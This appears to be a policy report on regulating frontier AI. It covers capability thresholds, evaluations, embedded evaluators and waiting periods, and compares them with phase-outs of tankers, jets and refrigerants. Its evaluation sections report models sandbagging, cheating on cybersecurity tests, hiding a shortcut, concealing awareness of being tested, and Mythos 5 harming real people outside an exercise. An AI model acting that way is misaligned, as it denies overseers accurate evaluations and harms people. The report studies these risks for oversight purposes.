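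Studies of language models usually give the model a reason to score low. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review by AISI researchers, describes two such studies. In the first, experimenters told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. It did so, although it answered the same questions correctly under other instructions. In the second, the model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and read that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

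The first study shows that a model can fail selectively when instructed to, which is mainly a warning about developers, since they write the instructions. In the second, the model comes closer to acting for itself, but the experimenters supplied both the goal and the threat to that goal.

Weaker models are clumsy at scoring low on purpose. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one small model, Llama-3-8B, chose options E and F for 58 per cent of its answers when instructed to underperform, whatever the question. An examiner could notice that pattern, but stronger models may not leave one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared a set of models, some of which underperformed in tests, and a second team tried to identify those. AISI says the exercise evaluated ten detection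 methods. The second team could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the honest ones.

There is little evidence that models deliberately score low unprompted. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's December 2025 finding that models could sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet of them attempting it spontaneously. The closest case since then involves an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the model found the answer to a numerical task in a database it was not supposed to read, then gave a range that was "tight but not implausibly tight" because an exact answer would have looked suspicious. It deliberately gave a worse answer than it could have, but it did so to hide a shortcut rather than to appear weak.

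Models also cheat to raise their scores. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each and caught all five cheating. Some looked up answers online, and others probed the marking software. The stronger models were no more likely to cheat than the weaker ones. A regulator who raised every score to correct for possible sandbagging would therefore badly overestimate some models.

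*Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on scheming models with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which excited researchers read too much into anecdotes. Its criticisms include missing control conditions and exaggerated interpretation. Researchers who run such tests reply, in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, that extreme scenarios show what a model can do in particular circumstances, even if they do not prove that it will do the same in ordinary use. The studies give regulators good reason to check for sandbagging, but they do not provide a rate for adjusting scores.

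### Recognising a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2 December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of AISI's pre-release test runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

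Sandbagging requires more than evaluation awareness, since a pupil who knows she is sitting an exam usually tries harder. The model must also have a reason to score low and then hold back an ability it has. The 96 per cent figure comes from tests of conduct, so it does not show whether Mythos 5.2 hid an ability. The figure would also matter less if the model suspected a test almost as often in ordinary use, because its suspicion would then be a poor guide to when to behave differently.

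Knowing it is being tested can change how a model behaves, however, and in one experiment it made a model look better behaved than it was. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* summarises the experiment, in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning. Removing the thought that it was being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting the thought lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

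By contrast, OpenAI's recent study *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Believing it was in a test had not made the model cautious or weak.

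The size and direction of the effect of test awareness on Mythos 5.2 are unknown. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company does not estimate how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

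The problem may also become harder to detect as it grows. Testers mostly detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading its chain of thought, and Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, expects more capable models to conceal that awareness better.

### Testing standards, margins and fines

A law could set a minimum standard of elicitation. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases* would require testers to get close to a model's maximum ability, or to know how to extrapolate to it. The science is young, so a fixed list of techniques would soon be out of date. A rule tied to the developer's own practice would last longer. It could require the developer to test with the safeguards off and with the best tools it uses or sells, and to report refusals separately from failures.

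Testing the unrestricted version can be dangerous. Before the July incident, AISI had switched off Mythos 5's cyber safeguards and allowed it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access in such tests by default, which makes them safer but less like the conditions a real attacker would have.

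Singh and colleagues propose a remedy for selective reporting on Chatbot Arena that would also work for a regulator. The site would publish every result permanently and limit how many private versions a company could test at a time, perhaps to three. A regulator could keep dangerous results confidential and still require developers to register each test before running it, so that a company that ran ten tests could not report only the lowest score.

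Setting the legal threshold below the level of real danger protects against honest error but does little against gaming, because developers who know the margin can game the lower threshold instead. A margin that depends on uncertainty works better. Anthropic's estimate of 1.88 had a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. If a rule applied whenever the top of the interval reached 2, the company would have been covered, and it could have escaped only by measuring more precisely and showing that the true figure was lower. But statistical intervals describe random error, so if the testers held back, the whole interval would be too low.

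Fines work when someone can prove what happened. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, after investigators had obtained an admission and could examine the software. A prosecutor would find it much harder to prove that an AI company had tested its model half-heartedly. Penalties for missing or incomplete test records would be easier to enforce, because the regulator would not have to prove intent.

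Employees may still be the best source of evidence, as they were at Volkswagen, and the law would have to protect them. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outside evaluators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other staff more reluctant to talk.

### Comparing test scores with real use

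AI developers can run a partial equivalent of the road test by checking whether a model that looks weak or well behaved in tests looks the same when people use it. OpenAI monitors its own staff's use of its models and replays real conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a different model would continue them. Models that scored better in its tests tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where their estimates of the level of misbehaviour were wrong.

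The comparison has gaps. OpenAI simulates the replies of software tools when it replays a task, and the model can detect from small inconsistencies that the situation is artificial. Serious failures may be too rare to turn up in ordinary use, and when a safeguard blocks an action, observers can't see what the model would have done next. Dangerous abilities are even harder to observe this way, because hardly anyone asks for help with a biological weapon. The method works better for a threshold on general ability. If a model fails long programming tasks in the official test but customers use it to complete longer ones every day, the regulator has good reason to order a new test.

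Any rule that must apply before release faces a timing problem. Researchers tested Volkswagen's cars when they were already on the road, but an unreleased AI model has usually been used only inside the company that made it, and outsiders can see that use only if the company lets them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on governments to require this of its competitors too. He cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

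Such evaluators could detect most of the developer's methods described above. They could see how many versions a company tested, how much it spent on each test, and whether the figures on its internal charts matched those it sent to the regulator. A small trial at OpenAI in the summer suggests that this kind of access can reveal problems. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks with the company's code, documents and some of its technical staff. They found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

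Anthropic's terms are better on this point. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may publish its findings without the company's approval. Anthropic may ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. Even so, Anthropic cut a good deal from the public version of METR's acceleration assessment in November.

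The small number of evaluators is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

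Evaluators' independence is also a problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory.

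OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the access falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in one large reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit, will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The three dismissed researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI calls them a first phase and says they fulfil its commitments under the White House accord.

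None of the four projects is designed to check whether OpenAI reports its models' capabilities accurately or follows its own safety rules. That is understandable while no law ties duties to a capability score, because the company has little to gain from a low one. A legislature that created a capability threshold would need to explicitly assign these checks to embedded evaluators, and give them access to every test result and the right to report a discrepancy to the regulator without asking the company first.

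## Waiting periods triggered by a more capable model

A waiting period bars a developer from using a new model for a given purpose for a fixed time. Without one, an AI company can use a new model to help build its successor as soon as training ends, before the company's evaluators have had time to test it. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days.

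### The proposal and Anthropic's own rule

The waiting period is the fourth of five principles that Amodei wants in a federal law. Common Dreams (2026) summarises the other four. Companies would assess the risks before training a frontier model or deploying it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and a company would have to meet safety requirements before taking its models past specified capability levels.

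A waiting period is defined by its length, what triggers it, when it starts, which use it bars, and what is exempt. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the wording of both versions.

| | Proposed law | Anthropic's own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could increase it substantially | 14 days; the company may lengthen it |
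| Trigger | A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" | A model that advances the frontier of capabilities |
| Clock starts | Not stated | When training ends |
| Barred use | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models | Research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models |
| Exemptions | None listed, but the ban covers only capability work | Safety work |

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. This restriction differs in that no new model triggered it, and it stops the company from building a model rather than using one. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Smaller-scale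 work continues and will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it, as Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports from a footnote to the essay.

### Why a delay might help

Amodei's argument has three premises: AI speeds up AI research, a delay slows the loop in which each model helps build a better one, and people will use the time to test the new model.

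The best evidence for the first premise is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, so people are still needed.

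The second premise follows partly from arithmetic. If every model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, a chain of models building their own successors could produce at most about four generations a year, however fast the models worked. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26.

A wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose they work 1.5 times as fast with the old model as they would without AI, and twice as fast with the new one. In a 60-day wait they do work that would have taken 45 days with the new model, so they lose 15 days. If the old model doubles their speed and the new one would multiply it by ten, they lose 48 days. The rule therefore delays research little while models improve gradually and much more when a new model is far better than the last. That fits Amodei's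 comparison of the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Häggström, who thinks the companies should stop altogether, calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six more generations would give humanity 84 more days. He assumes for the sake of argument that no progress happens during the waits. If each wait delayed progress by only a quarter of its length, as in the first example, the total would be 21 days. Six waits of 90 days would add 135 days at that same rate, or 432 days if each new model were as large a leap as in the second example.

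METR's assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, and even the small trial of outside evaluators at OpenAI took three weeks. Fourteen days is too short for either, while 60 to 90 days is about right for the longer one. But a waiting period does not by itself require anyone to run tests, and it ends on schedule even if the tests settle nothing. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its Astra model was safe, and that the company released it anyway. The agency's power to lengthen the wait may therefore matter more than the number of days in the statute.

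### A series of small improvements

A law would have to turn "significantly greater capabilities" into a number. Suppose the trigger is a gain of 5 points on a capability index, and a company's current model, which has already gone through a waiting period, scores 150. The company then trains four more models, each scoring 3 points higher than the one before.

| Model | Score | Gain on the previous model | Must it wait? | Gain on the last model that waited | Must it wait? |
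|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 153 | 3 | No | 3 | No |
| B | 156 | 3 | No | 6 | Yes |
| C | 159 | 3 | No | 3 | No |
| D | 162 | 3 | No | 6 | Yes |

If the law compares each model with the previous one, none of the four models has to wait, although the last is 12 points better than the company's starting model. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that gain is about ten months of progress. If the law compares each model with the last one that went through a waiting period, B and D have to wait.

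The company may not have planned this. Developers often prefer frequent small updates, and a company that has always worked that way would escape the first rule simply because the rule is mis-specified. It would be gaming the rule if it had a model at 156 ready but first trained a weaker one at 153 just to split the gain in two.

Comparing each model with the last one that waited also handles measurement error better than the first rule, under which a gain missed once never counts again. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, a true gain of 6 will measure below 5 about four times in ten, so B could easily avoid the wait. But C would then be 9 points above the same baseline, a gain that is harder to miss.

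The second rule should specify that a model becomes the new baseline only after it has completed its wait. Suppose B begins a 60-day wait and the company finishes C 30 days later. If B became the baseline on the day its wait began, C would be only 3 points ahead and could start work on the next model at once, even though the weaker B was still waiting. If the baseline stays at the original model until B's wait ends, C is 9 points ahead and has to wait too.

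The law would also have to specify whose models a new model is compared with. If the baseline were the best model on the market, a company that was behind could improve by 10 points without waiting. Measuring from the company's own models would make it wait even when its rivals were already using something better. The measure would also have to capture improvement at AI research, the ability that drives the loop. Pretraining loss or a general index could miss that improvement.

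### When the clock starts

Anthropic's 14 days begin when training ends, but training has no natural end. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and an unfinished copy may already be better than anything else they have. Suppose a model passes the trigger on day 40 of a 60-day run of reinforcement learning. The company could use a saved copy for research during the last 20 days of training, before the 14 days begin. That would defeat the rule's purpose, but its wording does not exclude it.

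A company could also declare training finished early. It could stop on day 40, let the 14-day waiting period pass while its staff ran the usual tests, and then do the remaining 20 days of training as an "update", so the finished model would never go through a waiting period. It is also unclear whether a model helping with its own next round of training is working on a "future" model.

A statute could close most of these gaps by starting the clock when the developer deposits a fixed copy of the model with the regulator. Until the wait ended, the developer could not use any version above the trigger, finished or unfinished, for capability research. An update that raised the model's score by enough points would start a new wait.

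Someone would still have to check the dates, because the public sees only when a company releases a model, and staff may have begun using it months earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledges that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of progress because most research happens inside the laboratories. The risk assessments that Amodei proposes would at least create a dated record each time a company began training a model or using it internally, and embedded evaluators could check that record against the computer logs.

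### Safety work that also raises capability

Some uses of a new model are easy to classify. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and using a new model for such work would not make the next model more capable.

Some safety work also makes models more capable. If a model finds the flawed reinforcement learning tasks that teach its successor to cheat, the successor becomes more honest and probably also better at the tasks, because it is no longer rewarded for shortcuts. A tool that explains why a model fails can help prevent dangerous failures and also raise test scores. A developer could evade the waiting period by moving its most useful capability projects into a safety team, and even one acting in good faith would have trouble separating safety work from capability work.

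It is no easier to decide whether the ban should cover routine engineering. Amodei calls it mundane to use AI to make a chip's mathematical operations more efficient, and contrasts this with a model that builds its successor without human help. But more efficient operations let a company train a stronger model on the same chips. Banning such work would prevent most of the company's engineers from using the new model in their work for up to 90 days, while allowing it would let AI keep speeding up a large part of the research.

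An exemption for named tasks would be harder to abuse than one for "safety research" in general. The law could allow testing the new model, monitoring other models and repairing security flaws, and require a developer to ask the agency about anything else. It could also bar the developer from training a successor on any text or code the new model wrote during the wait. Some useful safety research would then start two or three months late, which is a real drawback if the delay is meant to give safety research time to catch up.

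### Critics who want a ban

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September, before Amodei made this proposal. Besides banning superintelligence permanently, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Individuals who broke or circumvented the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Amodei's waiting period would only slow the use of AI to develop new AI, but Casar says the bill would immediately halt the capacity of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce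 Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

A pause avoids the problem of small steps, because the developer has to stop however small the next improvement is. The permanent ban still needs a threshold, and the sponsors describe it in two ways. In their summary, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while in their press release it covers those that exceed human performance across most domains. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet the first description. The ban also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, a capability no one could safely test in full.

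The sponsors do not trust companies to stop voluntarily. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office lists earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt development if it outpaced their safeguards, and says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. OpenAI's September training pause and Anthropic's six-week delay are partial exceptions, but each company set its own terms.

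Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes companies can do this safely, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. His answer would show how much of his case depends on China.

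Other critics doubt that the waiting period would do enough even if it worked as intended. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. The arithmetic above supports his view more for gradual improvement, where a 60-day wait might delay a company by 15 days, than for the sudden leaps that worry Amodei most. Westover and Sheffield object more fundamentally that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. If so, more time for testing may mostly give companies an official stamp of approval.

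### Incumbents and rivals

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the opposite complaint. He argues that regulation suited to laboratories with large legal teams lets incumbents write the rules and shut out competitors, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could stop a model. His first point applies better to audits and licences than to a waiting period, which burdens the leading companies most and might not affect a small company behind the frontier at all. But the leaders could still influence what counts as a significant gain, especially if the law relied on an index that one of them had built.

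Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for its proposals. He points out that the only federal bill the company has promoted, the AEGIS draft, did none of what the essay describes. Amodei says passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities, so Bullock suggests writing the bill and asking whether Anthropic supports it.

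Competition is the main reason to put a waiting period into law. As 80,000 Hours explains, every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

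An American law would apply equally to all of these companies, but not to Chinese ones. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. By the earlier figures, two 90-day waits a year would delay an American company by 45 days if models improved gradually and by 144 days if each was a large leap. A delay of 144 days would use up much of the lead, which is why Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips and an agreement with China.

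### OpenAI's evolving limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an alternative, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor the models.

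OpenAI's plan is stricter than a waiting period in one respect. After a 90-day wait, a model that nobody understands may start work on its successor unless an agency steps in, while under OpenAI's plan the developer would have to stay below the threshold until it had the safeguards. But the plan has no arbiter and no consequence for a company that ignores the limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the central difference between the plans is whether decisions are made by agreement among the laboratories or by law.

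Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. An agreement without an inspector would leave them in the same position. A law could combine the two plans by barring a new model from capability research for at least 60 days, and after that until an outside evaluator confirmed that people could monitor it. A developer would then gain much less by starting the waiting period early, because finishing it would no longer be enough to allow that use.

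## How other sectors have phased out old products

A phase-out schedule sets a date after which people may no longer make, sell or use an old product, whereas a waiting period delays the use of a new one. Governments have written phase-out schedules for oil tankers, jets, refrigerants and ciphers. Most of the old products went out of use, but owners kept many of them in service for years through extensions, conversions and cheap upgrades. Without a schedule, old products can stay in use for decades. The US Congress exempted existing coal plants from its limits on new ones and set no date for closing them, and many ran for half a century.

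### The parts of a schedule

Suppose a city wants to retire its diesel buses. It has to say which vehicles the rule covers, for instance all buses above five tonnes. It needs a measure, such as age or exhaust emissions, to set each bus's retirement date. It may add interim steps, such as replacing half the fleet by 2028, so that operators don't leave everything to the last year. It will probably grant exemptions, perhaps for buses that run fewer than 20 days a year. It also needs proof that each bus has been withdrawn, such as a scrapyard's certificate.

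An operator can try to exploit any of these parts. It could register a bus as a goods vehicle, fit a filter that brings the exhaust just under the limit, or sell the bus to the next town and report it as gone.

Grandfathering, the most generous exemption, frees products that existed before a rule from some or all of it. The coal plants were grandfathered, while the tankers and jets got only extra time.

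### Single-hull tankers

A single-hull tanker has one layer of steel between its oil and the sea. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a requirement for double hulls, with a long timetable for existing ships. According to IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*, governments agreed on a stricter timetable in April 2001, after the Erika disaster off France, and tightened it again in December 2003. By then another single-hull tanker, the Prestige, had sunk off Spain.

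The final timetable sorted ships by type and delivery date. Large tankers without separate ballast tanks (category 1) had to leave service in 2005. The final date for more modern or smaller ships (categories 2 and 3) moved from 2015 to 2010, according to IMO's *Tanker safety*. Within those two categories, older ships had to leave service first, each on the anniversary of its delivery.

According to IMO's *Contexte sur les pétroliers à double coque*, flag states (the countries where owners register their ships) could let a category 2 or 3 tanker keep operating past its phase-out date if it passed a survey of its condition. The extension ended on the ship's 2015 delivery anniversary or when it turned 25, whichever came first.

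| Year of delivery | Ordinary final year | Age by then | Latest year with an extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 2006 | 28 | None available |
| 1982 | 2008 | 26 | None available |
| 1988 | 2010 | 22 | 2013 |
| 1994 | 2010 | 16 | 2015 |

The extension mainly helped owners of the youngest ships, because those ships lost the most working life under the ordinary phase-out dates. Tankers with a double bottom or double sides, but not both, had a separate exemption.

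Port bans made these extensions less useful. The Bahamas, a large flag state, intended to grant them, according to a list of national policies from the insurer Steamship Mutual. But a tanker with a valid extension could still be unable to unload in Europe, because the European Union planned to turn away any tanker operating on one after 2010. After 2015, it planned to turn away all single-hull tankers, including those with double bottoms or sides.

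Some owners took their single-hull tankers out of the rule's coverage by converting them to ore carriers. The Stellar Daisy, built in 1993 as a very large crude carrier, was converted in about 2009 and sank in the South Atlantic in 2017, killing 22 people. The conversion removed the risk of a crude oil cargo spill, which the rule was meant to prevent, but it also kept an ageing hull at sea in a trade that strained it differently.

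The schedule still removed a large part of the fleet. *Single-hull phaseout accelerated in IMO compromise*, in Oil & Gas Journal, cited an analyst's forecast that the fleet would lose about 40 per cent, or 122 million tons of carrying capacity, by 2010. Large oil spills from tankers fell from about eight a year in the 1990s to about two in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, the tanker owners' pollution federation. Double hulls cannot explain the whole decline, because large spills had already fallen by more than half between the 1970s and the 1980s.

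### Noisy jets

The United States phased out jets based on their measured noise rather than their age. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts aircraft into noise stages by how loud they are at take-off, at landing and to the side of the runway. The Airport Noise and Capacity Act of 1990 gave airlines until 31 December 1999 to stop flying jets above 75,000 pounds that did not meet the Stage 3 limits, according to *Aviation and the Environment* (2001) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office.

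Airports had been writing their own noise rules, and GAO warned in 1990 that uncoordinated restrictions would spread after 1995 and make airlines use their aircraft inefficiently. It estimated that a national phase-out of noisier jets would cost up to $5 billion, depending on how many jets airlines replaced and how many they modified. Congress set a national deadline for the phase-out and in return limited airports' power to restrict the quieter Stage 3 jets.

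The act also required interim dates and yearly reports from each airline, according to OpenJurist's *49 USC 47528*. The FAA let airlines choose between two sets of interim steps. An airline could cut its Stage 2 fleet by 25 per cent by the end of 1994, 50 per cent by 1996 and 75 per cent by 1998. It could instead raise the share of Stage 3 jets in its fleet to 55, 65 and then 75 per cent by the same dates.

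The second option was easier for a growing airline. An airline with 100 jets of each kind could reach 55 per cent by buying 23 new quieter jets while keeping every noisy jet it owned. The final deadline closed this loophole by requiring the Stage 2 share to be zero.

Many old jets stayed in service by meeting the Stage 3 noise limits. A background paper for the House Subcommittee on Aviation lists the usual ways to comply. An airline could buy new aircraft, put new engines on old ones, or fit a hushkit, a set of parts that makes an existing engine quieter. It could also limit the aircraft's weight and flap settings, which changed how the jet flew but did not make its engines quieter. The test allowed a jet to exceed the limit by up to 2 decibels at one measuring point if it made up for that at the others.

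Suppose the limit for a certain jet is 100 decibels. The old version measures 103, the same jet with a hushkit measures 99.5, and a newly designed replacement measures 92. Both the jet with the hushkit and the replacement comply, but the first emits more than five times as much sound energy. The airline has not gamed the rule, because the measured noise has fallen, but the two jets count as equal under a pass-or-fail limit. Products cluster just inside such a limit, as Japanese cars did at the weight steps in their fuel-economy standard.

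In 1999 the EU adopted a ban on adding jets to its registers if they had been fitted with hushkits to meet noise limits. The United States, whose companies made the hushkits, complained to the UN's aviation agency. In 2002 the EU replaced the ban with a directive that let airports restrict "marginally compliant" jets, with or without hushkits. These were jets that met the noise limits by a combined margin of no more than 5 decibels across the three measuring points.

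Some aircraft were still exempt after the American deadline. In April 2000, four months after the deadline, Congress changed the law to exempt certain aircraft and allow some Stage 2 flights, according to the FAA's *Changes in Permissible Stage 2 Airplane Operations* (2000). Jets under 75,000 pounds, which include most business jets, did not have to meet Stage 3 until 2016, as GAO noted in a later report.

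Even so, a speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing held after the deadline said that the number of Americans living with unacceptably high aircraft noise had fallen from about 7 million in 1978 to an estimated 500,000. The fall began 12 years before the act, so the act explains only part of it. Noise Pollution Clearinghouse, a campaign group, had predicted that growth in flights would more than cancel out the gain from quieter aircraft. The speaker's figures suggest that this had not happened by then.

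### Refrigerants and the credits for HFC-23

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits how much of each ozone-depleting gas a country may make and use. It doesn't set a date for retiring individual refrigerators or air conditioners. Owners can keep using an old one until it breaks, but the gas to refill it becomes scarce.

Rich countries had to stop making new CFCs, the most damaging refrigerants, by the end of 1995, and developing countries by 2010. Many manufacturers switched to HCFCs, which do less harm to the ozone layer and have their own schedule of cuts. Each cut is a percentage of a country's baseline, which is its consumption in an agreed earlier period.

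| Step for HCFCs | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at the baseline | 1996 | 2013 |
| First cut | 35% by 2004 | 10% by 2015 |
| Second cut | 75% by 2010 | 35% by 2020 |
| Third cut | 90% by 2015 | 67.5% by 2025 |
| Only servicing of old equipment left | 99.5% by 2020 | 97.5% by 2030 |
| Complete end | 2030 | 2040 |

When limits are set as a percentage of a baseline, a country with a higher baseline is allowed to use more. Governments agreed in 2007 that the baseline for developing countries would be their average consumption in 2009 and 2010, which were still in the future. A country that used 1,000 tonnes in each of those years could use 650 in 2020. If it raised its consumption to 1,200 tonnes for both baseline years, it could use 780.

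Smugglers exploited the difference in rules between developed and developing countries. After 1995, factories in developing countries could still legally make CFCs, which American garages needed for millions of older cars and the United States taxed heavily. At the 1995 rate of $5.35 a pound, a smuggler saved about $160 in tax on a 30-pound cylinder. Traders often labelled new CFCs as recycled, because the rules allowed trade in recycled CFCs and inspectors could hardly tell the two apart.

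A different climate scheme then began to pay factories for making more of a gas that the protocol was phasing out. Plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, as a by-product. A 2005 paper from the UNFCCC, the UN's climate body, explains that most plants vented HFC-23 because it has little market value and, not being toxic, was not subject to discharge rules. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), plants in developing countries could instead earn carbon credits by destroying it, and sell them to rich countries that had to cut their emissions.

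The credits could be worth more than the refrigerant. The scheme counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a plant's HFC-23 by-product amounted to 3 per cent of its HCFC-22 output, each tonne of HCFC-22 earned it 0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits. At €10 a credit, that is €3,510, and destroying the HFC-23 cost only a small fraction of this. If the plant cut the by-product to 1.5 per cent, it would lose half the credit income.

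The UNFCCC paper had already recorded the argument that credits might delay the phase-out of HCFC-22. The scheme's designers therefore limited the share of by-product that could earn credits, and accepted only plants with several years of past production. These safeguards did not work well. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits than in periods when they could. Total output of HCFC-22 also seemed to depend more on the credit rules than on anything else. A published comment with the same main title calls his evidence compelling.

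This is good evidence of gaming because each plant can be compared with itself over time. The plants produced more HFC-23 when doing so was profitable, whereas a badly designed plant would produce a lot of it all the time.

The campaign group NRDC argued in *The Curious Case of HFC-23* that the payments, which went to 19 projects, subsidised HCFC-22, pushed down its price and discouraged manufacturers of air conditioners from switching to safer gases. Another campaign group, Carbon Market Watch, pointed out in *Digression* (2010) that the Montreal Protocol does not control HCFC-22 used as a raw material for other chemicals, so factories could keep producing HFC-23 as a by-product after the phase-out. In 2011 the scheme's board cut the share that could earn credits to 1 per cent. The EU stopped accepting the credits in 2013. Since 2020 an amendment to the protocol has required countries that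 ratified it to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, so factories there must now do this without payment.

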